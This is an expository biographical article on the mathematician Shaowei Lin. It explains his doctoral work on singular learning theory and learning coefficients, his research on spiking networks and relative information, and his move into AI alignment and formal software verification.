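# Shaowei Lin: from algebraic statistics at Berkeley to AI safety research

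## Career and the ideas behind it

Shaowei Lin is a mathematician who came to AI safety from algebra and statistics. In his 2011 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, he took Sumio Watanabe's theory of how certain difficult statistical models learn and made it computable for a large class of them. Some AI safety researchers have taken an interest in Watanabe's theory because it covers neural networks. More recently, Lin has worked on another approach to safety, which uses computer-checked proofs to show that software meets its specification.

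On his website, Lin lists his subjects as "the statistical learning theory of spiking neural networks" and dependent type theories for machine reasoning. The units of a spiking neural network communicate by discrete pulses in time, as biological neurons do. Dependent type theory is a formal language in which statements are types and proofs are programs, so a computer can check both. Lin's interest in learning theory goes back to his time at Berkeley. Type theory first appears in the talks on his site in 2017, after he had spent some years among engineers.

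Other researchers also publish under the name Shaowei Lin, at least one of them in biosensing, so the paper and citation counts that databases list under that name may combine several people's work.

### From Stanford to Singapore

Lin earned a BS in mathematics at Stanford before his doctorate at Berkeley, according to *Welcoming our new Director of Research, Shaowei Lin* (2023), an announcement by the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute. His doctoral supervisor was Bernd Sturmfels, and he worked in algebraic statistics, which studies statistical models through the polynomial equations that describe them. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Shaowei Lin* dates his PhD to 2011 and gives the thesis title as *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics*.

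Lin at first stayed on at Berkeley as a postdoctoral fellow, and in September 2011 he gave a seminar on Watanabe's theory at McGill University (Lin, 2011). The Topos Institute describes the postdoc as "Berkeley–Stanford" but does not say how long it lasted or how he divided it between the two.

Lin next worked in government research at Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR). The Topos Institute lists him as Deputy Head (Research) of the Sense-making Group at A*STAR's Institute for Infocomm Research. A biography on AMiner, an online database of researchers, lists him as Deputy Head for Research in the "Sense and Sense-abilities Programme", working on deep learning for wireless sensor networks. These may be two names for one job, or the group and the programme may have overlapped.

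A wireless sensor network is a set of small devices that measure something, such as temperature or vibration, and send the readings by radio. The devices often run on batteries, which radio transmission drains, so sending a short code instead of the raw readings saves power. Deep learning can find such codes. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input after passing it through an inner layer. If that layer is narrow, or if only a few of its units may be active at once (a "sparse" autoencoder), the network has to find an efficient description of the data. In early 2016 Lin posted programming exercises on sparse autoencoders and deep networks, along with a note on hashing, which he introduced as a method for compressing information from a large space into a smaller one. The posts are teaching material, not sensor research, but they show how far he had moved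 from the algebra of his thesis.

Lin moved from A*STAR to the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) as Assistant Professor in Engineering Systems and Design. In his talks from this period, he began to combine learning with logic. At a conference on graphics processors in May 2017, he asked how to spread artificial general intelligence over the "internet of things", the everyday devices with network connections. He said the crux was "to formally separate intents from implementations". People would state what they want in a formal language, and neural networks would learn to break each intent into smaller ones until a machine could carry them out. A year later, at a workshop run by AI Singapore, he spoke of neural and symbolic modules working together, and of efficient neural chips for every device. Much of his later work, on spiking networks and on the automatic construction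 of programs, is recognisable in these two talks.

Lin also worked at start-ups. The Topos Institute names two, Cues.sg and Awecom, and its 2023 announcement lists his position at Awecom as Head of AI.

Neither Topos nor AMiner gives start or end dates for the Singapore posts or the start-ups, and only AMiner gives an order, with A*STAR before SUTD. The dates of doctorates Lin supervised help estimate when Lin was at SUTD. Jin Xing Lim, who later became a colleague, was a PhD student there from September 2018 to August 2022, with Lin and Georgios Piliouras as advisors. The earliest SUTD theses by Lin's students date from 2019, so Lin would have begun supervising them in about 2015 if their doctorates took the usual time. These dates give only a rough range, since a supervisor can join late or stay on after leaving a university.

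### The doctoral students

Lin lists eight doctoral students on his site. The Mathematics Genealogy Project has only one of them, Zhangsheng Lai.

| Year of thesis | Student | Supervised with |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mohammad Abu Alsheikh | Hwee-Pink Tan, Dusit Niyato |
| 2019 | Zuozhu Liu | Tony Quek |
| 2019 | Zackary Xuereb Conti | Sawako Kaijima, Sam Conrad Joyce |
| 2020 | Zhangsheng Lai | Simon See |
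| 2020 | Aik Beng Ng | Simon See |
| 2020 | Gary Phua | Dario Poletti |
| 2022 | Jin Xing Lim | Georgios Piliouras |
| 2023 | Tenzin Chan | Dewen Soh, Chris Hillar |

All eight students had at least one other supervisor. That would fit a mathematician who contributes methods to other people's fields, though the list doesn't show who led the work. It also omits thesis titles, but some of the subjects are known from other sources. Lim wrote about incentives for people to build proofs and programs together, using theorem provers (software that checks proofs) and blockchains. Chan worked with Lin, Hillar and Sarah Marzen on learning rules for spiking networks, according to a talk Lin gave in December 2023. In 2018, Lim, Lai and Ng did a project on answering questions posed in ordinary language. These subjects range from neuroscience-inspired learning to the economics of mathematical proof, matching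 the two halves of Lin's description of his work.

### Topos and the Beneficial AI Foundation

Lin wrote to the Topos Institute in early 2021, when it was just starting, and spoke in its colloquium that April about program synthesis, which means automatically constructing a program from a description of what it should do. The institute announced Lin's appointment as Director of Research on 22 June 2023. The job was partly administrative, as the institute wanted scientific leadership and coordination for a growing team. It cited Lin's part in planning and carrying out more than 10 million US dollars of grant-funded research.

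Four days after the announcement, Lin spoke at the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, a meeting on how Watanabe's theory might help with AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want in ways that respect their preferences and principles. In December 2023 he was a facilitator at the Singapore Conference on AI. His conference profile, SCAI's *Shaowei LIN* (2023), says he aims to make machine intelligence "safer and more accessible for the disadvantaged".

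Topos now lists Lin as an alumnus but does not say when he left. On 24 September 2024 he gave a talk at the Topos seminar in Berkeley, *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024), though he may no longer have been on the staff. He presented a report on AI tools for verifying software, written with the organisation Atlas Computing. He also continued his work in mathematics, and according to his site he spoke on relative information at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2025. By September 2025 he had moved to the Beneficial AI Foundation. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), of which he is the third author, lists it as his affiliation.

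Later sources consistently place Lin at the foundation but give little information about Lin's job title. POPL's *Dafny 2026* (2026), the programme of a January 2026 workshop, lists Lin under the foundation, as do the slides for a Paris presentation on 20 April 2026, Tegmark's *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (2026). Lin presented the part on next steps, but the slides don't give Lin a job title. The title of Chief Scientist comes from the CV of Lim, a former student of Lin's who joined the foundation as a research scientist in April 2026 and names Lin as a referee. Lim is well placed to know the title, but the CV doesn't give the date Lin started in the post.

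The foundation works on formal verification, which Bursuc and colleagues define as producing a machine-checkable proof that code meets its human-written specifications. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than testing because it covers every possible input. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs (about 3 followed by 38 zeros), which is too many to test individually.

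One of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues assembled is to add two binary numbers written as lists of digits. The specification requires that, for any two lists of zeros and ones, the output is also a list of zeros and ones and its value is the sum of the input values. With the smallest digit first, the inputs (1, 1) and (1) stand for 3 and 1, so the output (0, 0, 1), which stands for 4, is correct. The specification doesn't prescribe how the program computes the sum. But the proof guarantees only what the specification requires. Without the clause about the sum, a program that always returns a single zero would pass. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their collection that allowed trivial solutions, partly because the people who wrote them had not captured everything they meant.

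To make AI safer, the Beneficial AI Foundation proposed in a job advertisement to deploy verified code written by an AI in place of an untrusted neural network. The network may still do the learning, but the deployed program carries out what the network learned and comes with a proof. The foundation's public project in 2026 is more conventional. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, described its aim as verifying the protocol behind the messaging service Signal and the protocol's implementation.

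### Models, relative information and singularities

Understanding the other half of Lin's work requires some statistics. A *statistical model* is a family of probability distributions, one for each choice of parameter values. A simple example is a model of a coin flip, whose one parameter is the probability of heads. A value of 0.5 describes a fair coin, and 0.9 describes a heavily biased one. Learning means using data to find parameter values whose distribution is close to the true one.

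For "close" Lin uses *relative information*, which most of the literature calls Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true distribution is q and the model's is p, then

I(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The value is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose that the true coin is fair, so that q = (0.5, 0.5), and the model has p = (0.9, 0.1). The relative information is

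0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

A particular sequence of five heads and five tails has probability 0.5¹⁰ with the fair coin and 0.9⁵ · 0.1⁵ with the biased one, so it is about 165 times as likely with the fair coin. The natural logarithm of 165 is 5.1, which is ten times the relative information of 0.51. Relative information is thus the average evidence against the model per observation.

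Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the biased coin is the truth and the fair coin is the model, the sum is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The sum is larger when the fair coin is the truth and the biased coin is the model, because half of all tosses then come up tails, which the model treats as rare.

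Now suppose a model of the coin has two parameters, a and b, and the probability of heads is 0.5 + ab. Both parameters lie between −0.7 and 0.7, so the result is always a valid probability. If the coin is actually fair, the model fits perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form two lines that cross at the origin, whereas an ordinary model would have a single best point. No amount of data can distinguish one point on these lines from another.

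A model of this kind is called *singular*. More generally, a model is singular if different parameters can give the same distribution, or if the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in the parameters, is not invertible at some parameter values. Neural networks are singular because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but not what the network computes.

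Textbook large-sample theory assumes that relative information, as a function of the parameters, is shaped like a bowl around one best setting. This holds for the one-parameter coin, whose probability of heads is 0.5 + a, because its relative information is about 2a² near a = 0. For the two-parameter coin, relative information is about 2a²b², which is zero everywhere on the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The usual formulas fail because there is no single best setting.

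Watanabe's *singular learning theory* (SLT) describes what happens in such cases. It uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities to change coordinates until relative information takes a simple form. Lin explained in the McGill seminar that central limit theorems apply to this form. The form also gives the learning coefficient, a number that replaces half the parameter count as the measure of the model's complexity and governs how well the model predicts new data.

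The theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but someone still has to find them for each model. Lin took up that task in the thesis.

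## The doctoral thesis and singular learning theory

*Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (Lin, 2011) starts with the basic statistical problem of choosing between models that could each explain the same data. Its first example is a coin that lands heads 53 times in 100 tosses. The coin is fair in one model, while in another its probability of heads is an unknown ω between 0 and 1.

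Choosing the model with the higher maximum likelihood, the highest probability it can give to the data, is an obvious method, but it leads to overfitting. It never selects the simpler model when that model is a special case of the other, as the fair coin is of the biased coin, with ω = 0.5. The fair coin gives the observed sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, while the biased coin gives it up to 9.4 × 10⁻³¹, at ω = 0.53. The biased coin would have the higher maximum likelihood for any result except exactly 50 heads.

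The *marginal likelihood* is the probability of the data averaged over all parameter values. If every ω is equally likely beforehand, the biased coin's average is about 1.2 × 10⁻³¹, and the data are almost seven times as probable under the fair coin. The biased coin's average is lower because most values of ω fit the data badly. At ω = 0.9, for example, the data have a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰.

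For most models this average is a hard integral, so statisticians approximate it. The standard tool is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

log marginal likelihood ≈ log maximum likelihood − (d/2) log N,

where d is the number of parameters, N is the sample size and log is the natural logarithm. For the biased coin the penalty is ½ log 100, which amounts to dividing the maximum likelihood by 10. That gives 0.94 × 10⁻³¹, fairly close to the exact 1.17 × 10⁻³¹.

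With a lot of data, only parameters near the best setting contribute to the average. If relative information is shaped like a bowl around that setting, the region that still fits well is about 1/√N wide in each direction, so its volume shrinks like N^(−d/2). The penalty comes from the logarithm of this volume.

### When parameter counting fails

Lin's third model has a hidden step. Someone flips a coloured coin, which shows blue with probability t. After blue they toss a fair coin, and after red a biased one with probability ω of heads. Only the second toss is visible. Its probability of heads is t/2 + (1 − t)ω, which equals ½(1 + xy) with x = 2ω − 1 and y = 1 − t. Apart from scale, this is the two-parameter coin of the previous section. When the true coin is fair, the best settings form the crossed lines x = 0 and y = 0.

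In 100 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.05, so a coin within 0.05 of fair is hard to tell from a fair one. For the ordinary biased coin, a tenth of the parameter range is that close to fair. The mixture is that close when xy is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true for a third of all parameter settings. The BIC, with d = 2, treats this fraction as about 1%.

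Watanabe's formula corrects this. For data from a true distribution that the model contains,

log marginal likelihood ≈ log true likelihood − λ log N + (θ − 1) log log N,

where the true likelihood is the probability of the data under the true distribution. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and θ, a whole number, is its multiplicity. A regular model has λ = d/2 and θ = 1, which brings back the BIC's penalty.

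Hironaka's theorem guarantees coordinates in which relative information is a product of powers of the coordinates, times a factor that is never zero. The exponents determine λ and θ. If a coordinate μ appears as μ^(2κ) in relative information and as μ^τ in the volume factor from the change of coordinates, its score is (τ + 1)/(2κ). The lowest score is λ, and θ is the number of coordinates that share it. If the new coordinates come in several patches, λ and θ come from the patch with the lowest λ and, among ties, the highest θ.

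For a regular model with relative information x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv gives u²(1 + v²), and the area element gains a factor of u. The score of u is then (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals d/2, as expected for a regular model. The coin mixture needs no substitution, because its relative information is already about x²y²/2 near the crossing. Both coordinates have score ½, so λ = ½ and θ = 2.

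At N = 100 the mixture's penalty is therefore ½ log 100 − log log 100, or about 0.78, whereas the BIC penalty is 4.6. For a sample with exactly 50 heads, computing the integral directly gives a true penalty of 1.00, compared with 2.08 for the ordinary biased coin. The mixture has a smaller penalty despite having one more parameter because so many of its settings describe a nearly fair coin.

In *What is Singular Learning Theory?*, the slides for a talk in Seattle, Lin (2012) gives the multiplicity for this example as 1. That must be a slip, because the same slide has the integral shrinking like N^(−1/2) log N, which requires θ = 2, the value in the thesis.

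Lin points out that a singularity also affects the points around it, which matters because real data almost never fall exactly on a singular point. If the true probability of heads is anything but ½, the mixture has θ = 1 and the log log N term disappears. But for a frequency q above ½, his approximation contains the constant log(1/(2q − 1)), which grows without limit as q approaches ½. At q = ½ + 1/N it equals log(N/2), so the constant restores the extra logarithm.

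### Fiber ideals

The coin example is easy because its relative information can be simplified by inspection. In general, relative information is a sum or integral of logarithms. Algorithms exist for finding the right coordinates, but running them on such functions can require an impractical amount of computation. Lin's main contribution was a way to work with polynomials instead.

Many singular models are regular models whose parameters are written as functions of other parameters. The coin mixture, for example, is an ordinary coin whose probability of heads, u, is a polynomial in t and ω. Lin calls such models *regularly parametrized*. They include all models with finitely many outcomes whose probabilities are smooth enough functions of the parameters, as well as multivariate Gaussian models and many networks with hidden variables.

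In a model of this kind, each parameter of the underlying regular model is a function of the new parameters. Subtracting the parameter's true value from this function gives a difference. The *fiber ideal* consists of everything one can build by multiplying these differences by other functions and adding the results. The *fiber* is the set of parameter settings at which all the differences are zero, so the model reproduces the truth exactly. For the coin mixture and a fair coin, the differences for heads and tails are xy/2 and −xy/2, so xy alone generates the ideal.

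Lin proved that the learning coefficient is half the smallest real log canonical threshold (RLCT) of the fiber ideal over all points of the fiber. The RLCT measures how fast an integral shrinks as N grows. If f₁, …, fₖ generate the ideal, the integral of exp(−N(f₁² + … + fₖ²)) near a point shrinks like N^(−r/2) (log N)^(θ−1), where r is the RLCT at that point.

The proof uses the underlying regular model. In that model's own parameters, relative information curves upward in every direction from its minimum at the true parameters, so near them it lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared differences. Constant multiples do not change the rate at which the integral shrinks, so the sum of squares can replace the logarithms.

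Working with ideals is also practical, because the RLCT is the same for every set of functions that generates the same ideal. One can therefore pick generators with few terms and low degree. One can also divide a generator by any function that is never zero.

In the acknowledgments, Lin credits Watanabe with the starting point, writing that Watanabe taught him "to approximate Kullback-Leibler functions with sums of squares". Lin traces the idea to a discussion in September 2008 about models with finitely many outcomes. In October 2010, the statistician Mathias Drton asked whether fiber ideals could also be defined for Gaussian models, and Lin extended the idea in response by introducing regularly parametrized models. Watanabe co-organised a workshop on singular learning theory at the American Institute of Mathematics in December 2011.

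### Reading the answer off a diagram

To compute the RLCT of an ideal, Lin extended a technique that the mathematician Alexander Varchenko had developed for single functions. With two variables, it can be done on graph paper. Each term xᵃyᵇ that appears in the ideal gives a point (a, b). The *Newton polyhedron* is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal from the origin enters this region at some point (l, l), and the RLCT is at most 1/l. The multiplicity that goes with this bound is 1 if the diagonal enters through an edge and 2 if it enters at a corner.

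For the coin mixture, the diagonal passes through the only corner, (1, 1), so the RLCT is 1 with multiplicity 2, and λ = ½, as before. In the Seattle slides, Lin used a more complicated ideal, with generators x⁴, x²y, xy³ and y⁴. The diagonal crosses the edge between (2, 1) and (0, 4) at l = 8/5, so the RLCT is 5/8 with multiplicity 1.

The bound is exact when single terms generate the ideal, as in both of these examples. Otherwise it can be too high. If relative information were (x + y)² + y⁴, the diagram would give λ ≤ 1, but the true value is ¾. Replacing the coordinate x with x + y makes the bound exact, so using the method well means finding coordinates that turn the generators into single terms. Even a loose bound is useful, because a λ that is too high overstates the penalty and so gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood for large samples.

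### The 132 patients

Lin's main test case came from a 1989 paper by Evans, Gilula and Guttman on 132 patients with schizophrenia. The question was whether the length of a patient's hospital stay was connected with how often relatives visited.

| Visits | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 years or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 43 | 16 | 3 | 62 |
| Rare | 6 | 11 | 10 | 27 |
| Never | 9 | 18 | 16 | 43 |
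| Total | 58 | 45 | 29 | 132 |

In the simpler model, visits and length of stay are independent. In the larger model, the patients belong to two hidden groups, and visits and length of stay are independent within each group. The larger model has nine parameters, one for the relative size of the groups and four for the visits and stays in each group.

Lin, his supervisor Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu had already computed the marginal likelihood of the larger model exactly in *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models* (2008, published in 2009). They multiplied out the probability of the data into a sum of products of powers. Each product has a simple integral. For a single coin, the integral of ωᵃ(1 − ω)ᵇ from 0 to 1 is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!. The patient data produced 34,177,836 terms, and the computation took 16 days. The answer is a fraction with a 143-digit numerator,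 and the fraction's logarithm is −273.19.

Lin and colleagues gave a short formula for the independence model, and with the totals from the table it comes to −286.18. If all parameter values are equally likely beforehand, the difference of 13 means that the data favour two hidden groups by a factor of more than 400,000.

Lin could also compare approximations with the exact value. The BIC uses 9/2 in its penalty because the model has nine parameters, but the learning coefficient at the best-fitting distribution is 7/2. Counting parameters gives too large a value because the model can only produce 3 × 3 tables whose determinant is zero. A table of nine probabilities that sum to one has eight free entries, and the determinant condition leaves seven dimensions, so two of the nine parameters are redundant.

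| Method | Log marginal likelihood | Distance from exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | −273.19 | – |
| Learning coefficient 7/2 | −275.92 | 2.73 |
| BIC with 9/2 | −280.80 | 7.61 |

On the original scale, the approximation with the learning coefficient is too small by a factor of about 15, and the BIC by a factor of about 2,000. Both leave out a constant term, so neither should match exactly. These figures come from Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010), published in its final form in 2017. The thesis and the table at the end of the Seattle slides give −278.36 for the BIC because Lin counted eight parameters there. The correction makes the BIC look worse, though it too would have picked the right model on these data.

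The learning coefficient depends on more than redundant dimensions. If visits and length of stay were truly independent, it would fall to 5/2. Suppose all nine cells of the table are equally likely. One parameter setting that gives this result has two identical groups of equal size, and its RLCT is 6. Another has an empty group, whose four parameters can take any value, and its RLCT is 5. The learning coefficient λ is half the smallest RLCT, so λ = 5/2. This is why the theorem takes a minimum over the whole fiber, and why Lin had to work through so many cases.

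Using the learning coefficient is also circular, because it depends on the true distribution, which a statistician doesn't know. Lin proved in the thesis that, for a broad class of models, the best-fitting distribution can stand in for the true one if the model can reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. The model can't do this for the patient table, whose determinant is not zero, so Lin used the closest distribution in the model. In the 2017 paper Lin calls this choice "admittedly simplistic". Even if the true table had λ = 5/2, noise would almost certainly push the estimate to a table with λ = 7/2.

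There were two proposals for getting around this. Lin and the statistician Russell Steele suggested scoring a model by the best balance of fit and penalty among all its distributions, each with its own learning coefficient. They conjectured that this rule selects the correct model given enough data. Drton and Martyn Plummer instead took a weighted average over the possible true distributions. Their method needs learning coefficients as input, the kind of result Lin's theorem supplies.

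The exact integrals also served as a check on Watanabe's theory. Lin and colleagues used a three-parameter model in which one of two coins is chosen at random and tossed four times, with a fair coin as the true distribution. The BIC's penalty is 3/2 times the logarithm of the sample size, while Watanabe and Keisuke Yamazaki had derived a coefficient of ¾. When the sample grew from 112 to 128, the exact penalty rose by 0.0421 in base-10 logarithms. A coefficient of ¾ would give a rise of 0.0435, and 3/2 would give twice that.

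### Limits and later use

Exact integration soon becomes too slow. Lin and colleagues estimated that it could take more than 13 days for 5,000 observations, even with the three-parameter coin model. The learning coefficient avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on sample size, but finding it takes a lot of algebra. In the 2017 paper, Lin wrote that no programs existed for computing RLCTs and that his statistical problems were too big for the software that resolves singularities. His library handles only part of the work, such as Newton polyhedra. He did much of the patient example by hand, and the cases where a parameter is at the edge of its range, such as a probability of zero, fill most of an appendix.

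The theorem also applies only to certain kinds of models. Lin's methods work best when a model is a regular one with polynomials in place of its parameters. The 2017 version is more general because relative information only has to lie between two multiples of a sum of squares of analytic functions, which are functions that equal their power series near every point. But finding those functions, and then the coordinates that simplify them, is hard with nine parameters and not feasible for a neural network with billions. Researchers instead estimate a large network's local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained setting of the parameters, by sampling nearby settings.

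Lin's results have remained useful for models with enough algebraic structure. Piotr Zwiernik applied the approach to models on binary trees. He also contributed to the thesis a proof that ideals generated by single terms meet the condition for an exact Newton polyhedron bound. In 2026 researchers cited the 2017 paper in work on low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a large network using fewer computing resources by adding the product of two much narrower matrices to a matrix of the network's weights. The entries of that product are polynomials in the new parameters, and many pairs of matrices give the same product.

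## Relative information and the 2023 alignment summit

In June 2023, twelve years after finishing his thesis, Lin spoke about singular learning theory to AI safety researchers in Berkeley. His slides, *All You Need Is Relative Information* (Lin, 2023), open with a list of dates headed "Journey", his own account of what led him to the talk.

Lin dates his work on singular learning with Sturmfels, Drton and Watanabe to 2009. He lists the talk's title under 2011, as the lesson he took from the theory. Spiking networks, with Chris Hillar, follow in 2012. For 2016 he lists AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, and beside it he wrote "Inference without alignment is broke or brute." He lists dependent type theory and program synthesis under 2017, and category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them, under 2021.

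Lin doesn't explain the AlphaGo remark on the slide. On the next slide he describes program synthesis as "inference with alignment", so he may have meant that a system without a clear statement of what people want either fails or needs enormous computation. That is a narrower sense of "alignment" than the usual one in AI safety. Lin also drew up the list in hindsight for this audience, and its dates are rough, since according to the thesis, his first idea about singular models came in 2008.

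### How the theory reached alignment researchers

Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told the story in a 2024 podcast interview, Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. AlphaGo had helped turn Murfet, an algebraic geometer, towards machine learning too. He opened Watanabe's book, thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, and put it away for a while. He recalled that when he took it up again, the field was tiny and, apart from Lin, consisted mostly of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, largely in Japan.

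Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then wrote to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet overlooked the first email and originally answered that it could contribute nothing. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment and coming to believe that AI progress would continue. SLT predicts that a Bayesian learner can jump from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. In mid-2023 Murfet proposed looking for similar stages in the training of neural networks, by analogy with the development of an organism. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others helped turn this into a research programme called developmental interpretability.

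The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit ran from 19 June to 1 July 2023. The first week consisted of lectures on thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and SLT, which the Topos Institute streamed. The second week consisted of research talks in Berkeley. The call for participants, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), lists Murfet, Susan Wei, Lin, Oldenziel and Hoogland as speakers but does not name the organisers. Filan, who attended the lectures, described them to Murfet as something "you guys" were running, so Murfet's circle probably organised the event.

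Lin wrote the Topos announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023). His definition of alignment covers systems more intelligent than people, individually or in groups, and he gives transparency and fairness as examples of the principles these systems should respect.

Lin argued that to align an AI system, it helps to understand the structure of the knowledge and computation inside it and the process that builds this knowledge. He hoped that SLT would show what happens during learning, so that people could give AI desirable traits. He added that such understanding "will not solve AI alignment on its own", though he expected significant progress to require radical breakthroughs in this understanding.

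That claim is modest and general. Lin didn't name a dangerous behaviour that SLT would detect or a method for detecting it. His talk was also mathematical, and covered two projects that both involve relative information.

### Learning in spiking networks

Part of the appeal of spiking networks is that they could save energy, since their neurons communicate only when they fire. In a later talk, *Online Learning for Spiking Neural Networks with Relative Information Rate* (Lin, 2023), Lin set the human brain's 20 watts against an estimated 55 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4. That much energy would run a brain for over 300,000 years. (Lin's slide has more than 6 million, apparently because he forgot to divide by the 20.)

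Training such a network is hard because some of its neurons only store information, and there is no data on when those neurons should fire. Lin described the network's surroundings as a sequence of observations that the network can't change, and its memory as a second sequence that it can change. A *discriminator* sets the probabilities of the next memory state from the current memory and observation. A *generator* predicts the next memory state and the next observation together. Training aims to minimise the relative information per unit of time between what happens and what the generator predicts. Lin called this the *relative information rate*.

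If a single neuron fires twice a second on average and the model predicts one spike a second, the relative information rate is 2 ln 2 − 2 + 1, or about 0.39 nats per second. After ten seconds, the evidence from the spikes would typically favour the true firing rate over the model's by nearly 50 to 1.

The generator learns by raising the probability of whatever just happened. The discriminator is harder to train, because a change to it also changes the memories that the network will have later. For each discriminator parameter w, Lin's rule is

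change in w = −η · momentum · surprise,

where η is a small step size. The momentum records how the recent memory choices depended on w. It is a running sum of the derivatives of their log probabilities, with less weight on older choices. The surprise is the logarithm of the latest step's actual probability divided by the probability that the generator gave it.

Suppose a memory neuron has a 50% chance of firing, which w controls through an S-shaped logistic curve. If the neuron fires and there is no earlier history, the momentum is 0.5. If the generator gave firing a probability of only 0.1, the surprise, ignoring the observation, is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. With η = 0.1, w falls by 0.08 and the chance of firing drops to 48%. If the generator gave firing a probability of 0.8, the surprise would be negative and the chance would rise slightly. The discriminator therefore moves towards memories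 that the generator can predict. Older choices also affect the update, and with a discount of 0.9 per step, a choice made ten steps ago still has 35% of its original weight.

The rule has the form of a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning that adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the rewards that follow. Here the actions are the memory states, and the reward is negative surprise, because less surprise is better. The rule also includes the true probability of each observation, which is unknown, but any estimate works in its place. Because the environment doesn't react to the memory, errors in the estimate average out and only add noise.

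By December 2023 Lin, Hillar, Tenzin Chan and Sarah Marzen had a version for neurons in continuous time. When the receiving neuron fires, each generator weight jumps in proportion to the number of spikes that have arrived through that connection since the neuron last fired. Between spikes the weight declines at a pace that depends on the firing rate the model predicts. The jumps and the decline balance when the predicted rate matches the actual one.

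Lin derived the information rate and the learning rule mathematically, under mild conditions on the processes. The links to neuroscience are much less certain. In brains, the change in a connection depends on the order and timing of the spikes on either side of it, an effect called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In June, Lin wrote that his method explains the "triplet rule", a three-spike version of this effect, and that surprise "seems to explain" how dopamine adjusts learning. In December he labelled both claims conjectures. Neither set of slides includes a simulation or a comparison with recordings from neurons.

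In *Action-Driven Processes for Continuous-Time Control*, He and Lin (2025) approached the connection with reinforcement learning from the opposite direction. In an action-driven process, the state can drift smoothly, and actions that arrive at random times make it jump. A spiking network is an example, with each spike as an action. He and Lin compared two such processes. In the first, actions arrive at a fixed rate ρ and a policy selects each one. In the second, each action arrives independently at a rate of eʳ, where r is its reward. They showed that for large ρ, minimising the relative information between the two is nearly the same as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

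For a single choice between actions with rewards ln 3 and 0, the arrival rates are 3 and 1, and the best policy takes the first action three-quarters of the time. He and Lin present the two goals as equivalent in the abstract, but their derivation leaves a term that penalises policies for reaching states with high total reward. In this example the term is 4/ρ, or 0.04 if ρ is 100. The paper is purely theoretical, and they left learning algorithms for spiking networks to future work.

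### Relative information and the dual numbers

In the second project, Lin studied the algebra of relative information. A basic property is the *chain rule*, which splits the relative information of a two-step experiment into a part for each step. In the coloured-coin example from his thesis, the colour decides which coin someone tosses next. Suppose the colour and both coins are fair, but a model gives blue a probability of 0.9 and, after red, heads a probability of 0.9. The relative information for the colour is 0.51 nats. For the toss, it is zero after blue and 0.51 after red, or 0.26 on average. The relative information of the whole experiment is the sum, 0.77 nats.

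There is also a *product rule* for independent experiments. Lin allowed the probabilities to add up to a total T other than 1, as raw counts do. If two experiments have totals T₁ and T₂ and relative information I₁ and I₂, the combined experiment has a relative information of T₂I₁ + T₁I₂. The derivative of a product in calculus follows the same pattern, and so do the *dual numbers*. These have the form a + bε, where ε is not zero but ε² is, and multiplying two of them gives

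(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε.

If we write each experiment as T + Iε, where T is its total, I is its relative information and ε² = 0, multiplying these expressions gives the total and relative information of the combined experiment. For example, if a model assigns a 90% chance of heads to a fair coin, two tosses give (1 + 0.51ε)² = 1 + 1.02ε.

In *Relative Information and the Dual Numbers* (Lin, 2025), a talk on joint work with Hillar, Lin stated and outlined the proof of a theorem that relative information defines a functor into the dual numbers (a map that respects the way steps combine), and that this functor also preserves sums and products. The 2023 version covered finite sets, and the theorem extends it to much more general spaces. Lin credited other mathematicians, including John Baez and Tobias Fritz, with converse results showing that, under conditions such as continuity, only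 relative information and its constant multiples obey these rules.

In June 2023 Lin made a more ambitious conjecture, that relative information is a cocycle in Hochschild cohomology, a theory whose simplest cocycles are maps that obey the product rule of calculus. He also asked what the higher cocycles would be. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle either question.

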